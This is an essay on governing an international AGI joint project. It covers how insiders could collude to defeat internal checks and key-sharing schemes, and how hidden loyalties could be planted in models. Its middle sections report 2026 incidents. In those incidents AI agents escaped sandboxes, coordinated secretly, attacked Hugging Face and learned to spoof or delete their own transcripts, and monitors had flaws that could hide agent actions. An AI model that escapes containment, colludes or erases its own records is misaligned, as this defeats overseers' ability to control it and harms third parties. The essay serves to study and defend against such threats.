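Supporters of a joint project argue that separate labs will keep racing. Regulators could instead order every lab to pause at once, which would give the same break from racing without a merger. But regulators would have to recognise the danger in time and resist lobbying from the companies. Forethought accepted in its 2024 analysis that good regulation is hard to write in such a young field.

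Company boards were also not designed to hold political power. Shareholders choose directors to look after a business, and people without shares can't vote them out, however much the company's AI affects their lives. Bostrom would have boards meet more often and give them more resources for internal oversight, but he accepts that when progress is very fast, much would depend on the judgment and values of a few individuals, as it does with commanders in battle. The board of a joint project would face the same problem and have less experience of making quick decisions. Unlike a company board, though, it would have at least some members who answer to elected governments.

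The last reply is that a government may take over the leading company anyway. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be easier targets than arms manufacturers, because they could make enormous profits, employ few people and be blamed for mass unemployment. American law already lets the government make companies put its orders first. A country that seized its leading lab in a crisis would have a national monopoly without the checks that allies might have negotiated.

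Forethought answers that governments can get what they need through contracts and partnerships, as they do from arms manufacturers. But it agrees that if a merger is coming, people should start working on a good version early. It also wants detailed plans for an international project to be ready in case an event suddenly changes the political mood. Governments could agree now on the checks they would insist on in a joint project while leaving the labs separate.

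## Would internal checks hold if insiders cooperate?

Most of the checks that governments could demand in a joint project require several people for actions that one person could otherwise take alone. These checks work well against a single dishonest employee, but their strength against a group depends on how many people would have to collude and whether the same pressure could sway them all.

### How many people it takes to defeat each check

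Forethought recommends such checks for any developer of very advanced AI. It regards senior executives as the most serious threat, since they may already have the permissions a plot would need or be able to demand them.

Under separation of duties, different teams control different stages of a model's development. One team might assemble the training data, another run the training, a third test the model and a fourth install it. Forethought wants human teams to keep this division even after AI can do all the technical work. Someone who wants to plant a hidden loyalty in the model then needs an accomplice in every team that would otherwise notice. That could take four accomplices, or only one if all four teams take orders from the same director.

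Code review means that several people read all the code used to build a model. With two reviewers, a plot to insert a flaw needs three people, the programmer and both reviewers. The programmer can act alone if the reviewers miss the flaw, which becomes more likely when AI systems write more code than people can read.

Joint approval requires several people, such as at least three out of five, to consent to a sensitive action, such as using a version of the model without guardrails, which will not refuse harmful requests. Any three of the five can defeat this rule by colluding. The main difficulty is deciding which actions count as sensitive. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can make a well-behaved model ignore its specification, and Forethought points out that technical staff fine-tune models routinely. If every run needed three signatures, the signatories would probably start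 approving requests without reading them.

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model weights. Changing even one weight produces a completely different code. The project calculates the fingerprint immediately after training, stores copies in several safe places and regularly checks that the model still matches. To alter the model later without being caught, a plotter needs help from whoever runs the checks. But the checks can't detect a loyalty that was already in the weights when the project calculated the fingerprint.

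Logs record who used a model, for what purpose and with how much compute. An independent team reads them because some misuse looks innocent in a single session and becomes suspicious only over many. To hide misuse, a user needs an accomplice who can alter the logs or mislead that team.

An audit for hidden objectives can fail even if every auditor is honest, because their methods may be inadequate or a manager may withhold evidence. Whistleblowing fails only if everyone who knows about the plot stays quiet or nobody acts on the report.

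| Check | People needed to defeat it | How fewer people might manage |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties among four teams | Up to four | One director commands several teams |
| Two reviewers for all code | Three | The reviewers miss the flaw |
| Approval by three out of five | Three | The rule doesn't cover the action |
| Fingerprints of the weights | Two | The loyalty is there before the first fingerprint |
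| Logs read by an independent team | Two | The logs omit some activity |
| Audit for hidden objectives | One manager who can withhold evidence | The methods are too weak |
| Protected whistleblowing | Everyone who knows | AI does the work, so few people know |

Adding up the middle column would exaggerate the protection, because the same person can help defeat several checks. In the earlier worked case, the director and the security chief together could have defeated nearly every check in the table. A better measure is the number of people who can't give each other orders or dismiss each other.

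Leaders can also abolish a check. Forethought concedes this, but thinks a check is harder to remove if it takes up little of researchers' time and other powerful people have come to rely on it. An international project has an advantage because its members can write the checks into the treaty, which the director has no authority to change.

Forethought also recommends realistic tests in which a team tries to obtain a model without guardrails and to insert a secret loyalty. The project could measure its resistance to collusion directly by giving the team the real permissions of two senior employees and recording how far it gets.

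### Separate auditors and risk monitors

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes two oversight bodies for a project run by the American government. One, an internal audit team, would check that staff follow the safety rules and look for dangers the rules miss. A Special Inspector General, like the one who monitored the reconstruction of Afghanistan, might lead it. American inspectors general have a legal right to see an agency's records, and they can subpoena information and receive reports from whistleblowers.

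The other body, a risk-monitoring team, would estimate the probability of a catastrophe before each major step, such as training a model or starting to use it internally. It would have no part in deciding whether to go ahead. People who badly want to proceed may persuade themselves that the risk is low, so the paper assigns the estimating to people with no other job. In a 1983 report, the American National Research Council also favored keeping risk estimation distinct from risk management, but it did not recommend separate staffs because they might communicate poorly with each other. The paper suggests weekly joint meetings to address this problem.

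Above both bodies, a board of technical experts would have to approve each major step by a supermajority. But any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, and only extending the halt would need more senior approval. This guards well against collusion because plotters with enough votes to proceed still can't prevent one honest engineer from stopping the run. Its weak point is that every request to halt goes through a single contact person. The paper proposes rotating this post among senior staff, and an international project could appoint two contacts from different countries.

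The paper does not cover the dangers of concentrated power, so its audit and risk-monitoring bodies are designed mainly to catch mistakes. A director who appoints the heads of both bodies can choose two friends. Member governments could prevent this by having different countries appoint the two heads and allowing only the full board to dismiss them.

### Nine keys for one model

The strongest form of joint approval in any of the proposals is in Intelsat for AGI, which would split the encrypted weights between its nine founders. At least two thirds of the founders (six) would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible".

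Cryptographers have known how to split a secret in this way since 1979. The project encrypts the weights with a key, which is a very large number. To let any two founders recover the key, the project draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each founder a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require six founders, the project replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine (a polynomial of degree five), so five founders who pool their points still learn nothing about the key.

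Any four founders could therefore keep the model locked, just as they can block a major decision.

This protects a model in storage. A running model is much harder to protect, because the chips need the weights in usable form. Once six founders have unlocked a model in an American data centre, they can't withdraw their consent, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy the model or keep it running. A model in training is even more exposed, because its weights change constantly and the engineers have a usable copy before there is a finished model to lock.

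Chips that decrypt the weights internally and never release them would reduce the danger. But the founders would then have to trust the chips' designers, and the host state would still have physical possession of the machines.

Researchers might use the model thousands of times a day, so the founders would have to approve broad kinds of use in advance. An operator who disguised a plot as approved research would not need six founders to cooperate. And if each founding government entrusts its part of the key to one official, a plotter needs only six officials, whose governments might know nothing about the plot.

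### Why independence matters more than signatures

Suppose each of the nine founders has a 10% chance of consenting to some misuse of the model, independently of the others. This figure and the others in the calculation are only illustrative. By the same method as for the five labs, the chance that six or more consent is

84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ + 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.0064%

or about 1 in 16,000.

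Now add a 5% chance of a crisis that affects all the founders, such as a war or a report that a rival is about to deploy superintelligence. In the crisis, each founder consents with a probability of 70%, and the chance that at least six consent is about 73%. The total is

0.95 × 0.0064% + 0.05 × 73% ≈ 3.65%

The small chance of a shared crisis makes misuse almost 570 times more likely. Requiring more signatures reduces this risk, but also makes it easier to block uses that everyone ought to approve. The last column below assumes that each founder has an independent 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request or being unreachable.

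| Founders who must agree | Misuse, if founders are independent | Misuse, with a 5% chance of a shared crisis | Legitimate use blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 0.0064% | 3.65% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.000008% | 1.0% | 23% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 0.2% | 61% |

Even if all nine must agree, a possible shared crisis makes misuse about 30 times more likely than it is with six independent founders. Halving the chance of the crisis reduces the risk at six signatures to about 1.8%. This lowers the risk more than adding a seventh signature would, and it doesn't block anything legitimate.

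Plotters might also invent the crisis. The director in the worked case told each government that the other four had agreed, and a project's AI could forge an intelligence report to frighten them all. Founders stay more independent if they have their own sources of information and can talk to one another over systems the project doesn't run. A waiting period before an approval takes effect would give them time to compare what they had been told.

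### What an audit can find

In the best-known test of audits for hidden objectives, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

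Lamerton and Roger's results support the same conclusion, since examining the training data revealed more than questioning the models did. Forethought therefore wants auditors to have access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code, its change history and the relevant logs.

Neither experiment included collusion. The researchers who planted the objectives did not then decide what the auditors could see. If a developer refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought's fallback is for internal teams to do the deeper audit and outsiders a shallower one. When managers may be plotting, this gives the best evidence to the people they can most easily pressure, though it is sensible when the worry is an accident. A treaty could instead count any refusal of access as a failed audit, so that the project could not use the model until the auditors had seen what they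 asked for.

### How long it took to notice rogue agents in 2026

Real incidents in 2026 tested how quickly developers notice misbehaviour inside their own systems. The misbehaviour came from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and nobody had instructed it.

OpenAI was running agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. In May the agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages, and by late May they had found a way to reach the internet, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. OpenAI did not take the store offline and rebuild it until early July. Its security staff repaired the fault without understanding what the agents had been doing, according to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026), and the tests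 resumed.

On 8 July the agents found another way to communicate. Over the next few days, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

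Other developers were slow too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outsiders' systems without permission. Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July, and they came from tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on that claim.

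These delays occurred even though the developers had every reason to want to know. OpenAI's staff acted in good faith when they repaired the fault and let work continue, but a security chief who was part of a plot could have done the same, and outsiders would have seen no difference. However, future delays may be shorter, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards in these tests to see what the models could do, and it has since promised to pause activity when staff can't quickly explain an alert.

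During the incidents, the agents also worked out how to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, then spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several new flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. An international project would need to store its logs where neither the AI nor the staff whose work they record can alter them, for example by having several member governments each hold a copy.

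### Using AI to watch AI

A project with millions of AI workers can't rely on people to read everything those workers do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) faced this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had too much material to analyze manually in that time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. That model had itself taken part in the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the malicious activity.

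They noticed no lies in its analysis, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that will probably change.

The agents' cooperation is a more serious problem for AI monitors. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, yet more than 50 found the message board within hours of its creation. One agent became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents it directed often delegated work to others. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. A project that uses 100 copies of one model to watch each other should not count them as 100 independent guards, because the copies share the same training and whatever corrupts one may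 well corrupt them all.

An AI whose task is to report misconduct might behave differently from these agents, which were trying to cheat on a test, often because they believed their tasks were impossible. Cooperation was also not automatic, since about 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. But a monitor must report a plot as well as stay out of it.

Monitors are more independent if they come from another developer, and people can check them by reading random samples of the same material. Outside monitors are harder to get for a project with a monopoly. Under Intelsat for AGI, companies could still train models below the compute limit, and members could use these as monitors, although they would be weaker than the AI they were watching. Forethought also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Like refusals, these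 alerts would do less to stop a director.

### Outside evaluators since September 2026

Developers responded to the incidents by promising to give outsiders access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are independent experts working inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

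The accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems. In principle, a plotter would have to deceive or recruit people in all four layers. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and names neither a common auditor nor a testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the deal's loophole "giant" and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, but she has an interest in the answer because her own firm sells such audits.

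Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may object to these in public without revealing what was redacted.

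Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, for its evaluation work, and the two companies also have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

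OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

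The restrictions on talking to staff matter most for collusion. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four can read the company's internal messages. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

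Even with full access, evaluators could miss misuse by insiders, because they are looking for misbehaviour by models. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that secretly serves the developer's chief executive is doing what at least one person at the developer intended, so Apollo could answer its question correctly and still not detect the scheme. The accord likewise concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.

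Embedding evaluators is still a large improvement on testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from this conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports it. Hidden loyalties would also enter a model during training, so an evaluator who is present then is more likely to find evidence of them.

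An international project could adopt METR's terms at Anthropic but have the member governments select and pay the evaluators. The director could then neither pick sympathetic evaluators nor threaten their income. The evaluators' mandate would also have to cover the conduct of the project's leaders.

### Whether employees would speak up

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak says he heard that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and adds that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*,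 2026).

OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part in the firing of the three researchers. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says an investigation found that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It gives no details, and the researchers dispute the charge.

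Outsiders can't tell who is right, and this would be even harder in an international project. Its secrets would be more dangerous, so its confidentiality rules would be stricter. A director involved in a plot could dismiss anyone who talked to an auditor for breaking those rules, and outsiders wouldn't know whether the charge was true or invented.

Fear of dismissal can greatly reduce the chance that anyone reports a plot. Suppose each person who learns of the plot has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, again an invented figure. If 40 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. If fear halves each person's chance of reporting, that falls to about 64%. If AI has done most of the work and only three people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 14% without the fear and 7% with it.

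*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a formal channel for dissent, modelled on one at the American nuclear regulator. An employee's complaint would go to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, who would have to resolve it. The employee could stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case, and could appeal the decision. Anonymity gives less protection when the staff is small, because a director with 40 researchers can often guess who knew about the problem.

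American law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". According to the paper, such a danger is hard to prove for AI because experts disagree about the risks. The paper suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Staff of an international body may fall outside national whistleblower laws, so the treaty would have to protect them. It could let every employee speak to the auditors without permission, and require a panel chosen by the member governments to approve the dismissal of anyone who had recently done so.

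## To whom would the project answer?

Most of these safeguards depend on the member governments, which would choose the evaluators, appoint the heads of the audit teams and decide whether to approve the dismissal of anyone who had reported misconduct. The safeguards help only if the governments use these powers properly and someone can hold them to account when they don't.

### From the voter to the contractor

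A project is accountable to people who can find out what it has done and can punish or replace those responsible. Voters would have this power over an international AI project only through a long chain. In Forethought's Intelsat for AGI plan, for example, the Netherlands is a founding member. Dutch voters elect a parliament, which can bring down the government. The government chooses a board member, the board supervises the director, and the director supervises the contractor that builds the AI.

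| Who oversees whom | Sanction | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters oversee parliament | Vote its members out | AI is one issue among dozens, and the important decisions are secret |
| Parliament oversees the government | Dismiss ministers or refuse money | Most members lack the clearance to read test results |
| The government oversees its board member | Recall | The government knows mainly what the board member tells it |
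| The board oversees the director | Dismissal by vote | The director writes the reports, and one country can't dismiss him alone |
| The director oversees the contractor | End the contract | The contractor keeps the logs, and replacing it could halt the project |

Even honest people pass on less than they know. Suppose a warning has an 80% chance (an illustrative figure) of passing each of the five links between the contractor's staff and voters. It would then reach voters about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If an auditor could report directly to parliaments, the warning would cross only two links and get through 64% of the time.

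The power to punish also weakens along the chain. Dutch politicians can dismiss Dutch ministers, but the Netherlands would hold less than 2% of the shares if the eight smaller founders split theirs equally. The US government, with 52%, answers only to Americans, and Congress can remove a president only through impeachment, where conviction takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Intelsat's oversight of its operator was also weak. COMSAT, the private American company that managed the satellite network for its first 15 years, also represented the United States, the largest member, on the governing committee, so it helped supervise itself. An AI contractor would be harder to replace than a satellite manager, because its engineers would handle the model weights and might be the only people who understood the systems.

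*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes how a European project might arrange these links. Each country would nominate a political representative to the board, which would have to approve each nominee by a supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director, receive quarterly reports from the project's leaders and stay out of daily operations. It would have a duty to serve the citizens of all member countries, but it would have no formal external oversight, so nobody outside could enforce that duty.

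Petropoulos and colleagues limit the politicians' role because governments might otherwise steer money towards their own industries. They also think public bodies often account for small sums in detail while nobody has to explain large strategic decisions. These are good reasons to keep politicians at a distance from a research laboratory. But a plot by insiders consists largely of daily decisions, such as who may use the strongest model and what goes into the records. The blueprint also lets the executive director appoint and dismiss the director of security, so a dishonest executive director could appoint an accomplice.

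The board could leave research to the director and reserve for itself the few decisions that change who controls the AI. The blueprint includes a useful plan for this, which names in advance the AI capabilities that would require the project to add new checks. Board members would then not have to win the argument for those checks for the first time during a crisis.

### Governments, their citizens and everyone else

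A project can answer to its member governments and still harm their citizens. If all nine founding governments want better tools for identifying protesters, the board approves the work and everyone follows orders. Forethought's draft treaty includes a commitment not to use the AI to persecute people, but lists it among the benefits that countries receive. Citizens persecuted by their own government would therefore need another government to complain on their behalf.

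People in non-member countries have no vote at any link in this chain. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect advanced AI to affect poorer countries with weak state institutions disproportionately, even though richer countries are building most of it. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* objects that a small number of people in a handful of companies now make choices that could affect everyone's future. A coalition would enlarge that group, but its nine founding members would represent only about 9% of the world's people.

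### A coalition of democracies or a global body

Forethought accepts this exclusion mainly because it thinks a global project is not feasible. The United States would have to give up a great deal of power, and Forethought fears that pressing for global democracy could lead the country to go ahead alone, which might end in something close to autocracy. A project under the United Nations would also need more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

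Forethought prefers weighted votes because, with one vote per country, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought also argues that global membership would add less than it seems to, because most beings whose interests matter, including future people, animals and digital minds, would have no vote in either case. This argument is weak, because leaving out future people does not reduce the claims of the billions of living people whom the coalition would also leave out.

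Its most striking evidence is a 2023 survey in which 64% of people in 24 countries, but only 31% in the likely member countries, approved of rule by a strong leader or the military. But according to Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), the median for all 24 countries was also 31%, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Forethought's 64% is probably an average weighted by population. India has about two fifths of the people in the surveyed countries, so it alone would contribute roughly 35 of the 64 points.

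If everyone in the world had an equal vote, the weighted average would be the right figure to use, and it would support Forethought's worry. If each country had one vote, the median would be more informative, and it gives no reason to think the typical country's public is more authoritarian than the likely members' public.

People can also approve of a strong leader without rejecting democracy. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) reports that majorities in all 24 countries surveyed called representative democracy a good system, with a median of 77%. The median was 26% for a strong leader and 15% for military rule. When Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, hardly anyone suggested replacing it.

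Opinions in the likely member countries are not fixed either. In Pew's 2023 data, 38% of Americans under 30 approved of at least one of the two authoritarian systems. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) reports that Republican support for such leaders had grown by 2025, when Trump was back in office.

Forethought has a better argument that doesn't depend on the survey. The members of a global body would be governments, many of which are already authoritarian regardless of what their citizens would prefer. Pew surveyed neither China nor Russia, whose governments would be among the most powerful members.

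The strongest objections to a coalition concern legitimacy and safety. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that democracies coordinate their AI rules and share chips with one another. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replies that a closed group couldn't verify what happens in countries it has shut out, and that those countries would have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. He points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency were meant for rivals as well as friends.

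Ryan criticises a plan for regulation, but his points apply more strongly to a joint AGI project, whose members would gain far more power over outsiders. Intelsat for AGI would give outsiders money and access to models, but Ryan objects to this role, in which poorer countries receive what the coalition chooses to hand out. Forethought concedes that a UN-led project would be more legitimate, that its own list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and that a coalition is less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to a race or a war.

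Distrust of the leading member makes this worse. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) found that a median of 23% across 36 countries surveyed had confidence in the American president's handling of world affairs. His government would appoint the board member with 52% of the votes.

The public would not necessarily reject a global body. Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries for *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* They found majorities against a world government only when they left its form unspecified and counted each country equally. Respondents committed to nothing by answering, however, and the governments that would have to give up power did not take part.

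Bengio takes a middle position. The labs he proposes would belong to democracies, but he wants their umbrella organisation to work with the UN so that a few rich countries don't hold all the power. He also wants the UN involved because computer viruses and engineered diseases cross borders, which means every country would have to pass laws and accept monitoring. He thinks poorer countries should receive some of the benefits of AI in return for signing.

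Governments could therefore let a coalition build the AI while a wider body inspected it, heard complaints and certified the most dangerous systems. Ryan wants a body broader than any coalition to handle certification. Most of the requests to the UN General Assembly in The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025) are for oversight of this kind, including an observatory to track progress and an international certification system. Inspectors from rival states would be a security risk, but they could check electricity use, read audit reports and question the director without seeing the AI's weights.

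### Suing an international organisation

Existing international bodies have caused serious harm, and their victims have had trouble getting redress. One reason is legal immunity, which keeps a host state's courts from controlling an organisation that belongs to many states.

In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen said the plant had polluted their air and water, and the IFC's own ombudsman criticised its supervision of the project. The farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven to one that international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can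 sue over some commercial activities.

The villagers still lost, because lower courts decided that the conduct at the heart of their complaint had taken place outside the United States. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022. Founders can also easily avoid the 2019 ruling, because the court said that an organisation's founding treaty can grant it more immunity. An AI treaty would therefore have to state which harms people can sue over and which court will hear their claims. If that court belonged to the host state, its judges could order the project to hand over records or stop work, so an international tribunal would be safer for the other members.

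The UN has such wider immunity. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, after sewage from the camp had contaminated a river. Almost 10,000 people died. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a commission to settle claims, but the UN never set one up. In 2013 it refused to consider the victims' claims, and American courts then dismissed their lawsuit because the UN had not waived its immunity.

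In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the Haitian people for the UN's role in the cholera outbreak. The UN announced a $400 million plan to fight the disease and help its victims, but governments contributed only a small fraction of the money. An AI project could repeat all of this. Its founders could promise a claims body and not create it, and its lawyers could argue that an AI system's harmful act was a matter of policy. The treaty could instead require a working tribunal and a fully paid-up compensation fund before the first training run.

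### Internal watchdogs

Some organisations rely on internal oversight offices. In 1994, the UN General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services to carry out audits and investigations. When its head, Inga-Britt Ahlenius, left in 2010, she accused Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon of undermining the office by blocking her choice of chief investigator. Ban's staff replied that she had not followed the rules for considering female candidates. Whoever was right, the dispute arose because the Secretary-General had a say in hiring the people who might investigate him.

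The IFC's ombudsman had a different problem, since he could find fault but couldn't make managers act on it. Allison Stanger's *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution* (2026) gives a corporate example. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 and funded it with more than $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting or warning the Oversight Board. An AI project's watchdog would need a budget and staff outside the director's control, and the power to suspend an activity until the project's board has answered its findings.

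### What the UN's founders wrote into its Charter

The UN Charter is a warning about how long unequal terms can last. *Research note on the UN Charter*, a preliminary study by Van der Merwe and Hadshar based on 20 hours of work, describes how the United States and Britain settled most of the Charter before the 50-nation San Francisco conference in 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China could block changes that smaller countries wanted. Campaign groups chosen by the US State Department won a mention of human rights and a formal role in economic and social affairs, but nobody listened to them on security or the veto.

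Most Security Council decisions need the agreement of all five permanent members, the four above and France, though the word "veto" appears nowhere in the Charter. As *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) explains, a treaty can create a veto through its voting rules without using the word. Intelsat for AGI does this by giving the United States 52% of the votes, which is enough to block any decision.

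Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some form of UN veto was close to inevitable. The US Congress insisted on one, and every great power wanted protection from the serious armed force the founders expected the UN to have. Founders of an AGI project would have the same motive, and probably a stronger one. In 1945 it was less certain how widely the permanent members would use the veto. The Charter exempts "procedural" matters, but within a couple of years the Soviet Union was using the veto on questions that had little to do with war and peace, such as which countries could join the UN. Forethought's draft leaves similar room for argument over what counts as deploying a model.

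A permanent member can also use its veto to protect itself. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly has since decided to meet whenever a member casts a veto and hear its reasons. The Stimson Center's *UN Charter Day Discussion* says this makes vetoes more damaging to a country's reputation, but that abuse of the veto is likely to continue. An AI treaty could bar a government from voting on an investigation into its own conduct, a rule that would matter most for the host state.

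Smaller countries at San Francisco hoped to revisit all this later. The Charter provides for a conference to review its terms, and it put the question of holding one on the General Assembly's agenda after ten years. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold the conference at an appropriate time, but it never has. Any amendment needs the approval of all five permanent members, so the countries that benefit from the veto can keep it indefinitely.

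### Remedies, and a project stronger than its members

Governments could add several kinds of public control. Each should be judged by whether it would still work once the project had become stronger than all its members together. By then no one could force the project to obey, so a control would work only if the project's staff and AI systems still chose to follow it, or if it did not depend on the project's cooperation.

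A parliamentary assembly could supervise the board, made up of members of the national parliaments or representatives whom citizens elect directly. Opposition politicians would be useful members because they have reason to expose what their own governments are hiding. The assembly would need real powers, like the European Parliament's power to dismiss the whole European Commission. In January 1999 the Parliament voted on whether to do so, after an auditor, whom the Commission suspended, gave its members evidence of fraud and mismanagement. The motion failed, but the Commission agreed to an inquiry by independent experts and resigned in March, hours after they reported.

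The European Parliament can dismiss the European Commission by vote. An assembly overseeing the AI project would need the same power over the director, and a small committee cleared to read secret files. The Commission resigned in 1999 because it could not govern without the Parliament and the member states, but a director with a loyal superintelligence could ignore a vote to dismiss them.

A court with access to secret records could settle whether an order is lawful. Otherwise, the staff and the AI could learn this only from the director. The United States has had a secret court for intelligence surveillance since 1978. In 2011 one of its judges noted that the government had, for the third time in less than three years, admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major surveillance programme. The judges could read secret papers but depended on the government to describe its programmes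 accurately. A court for an AI project would need technical staff to inspect the systems directly, and a lawyer to argue against the project in closed hearings.

A court has no army, so a project too powerful for governments to stop could defy its rulings. The court would have more power over the project if developers had trained the AI to treat the court's judgments as binding. The AI could then stop the director by refusing his orders after an adverse ruling, even when no government could. This protection lasts only until someone retrains the model or gives it a secret loyalty, so developers have to build it in, and outsiders have to test it, before the project becomes that powerful.

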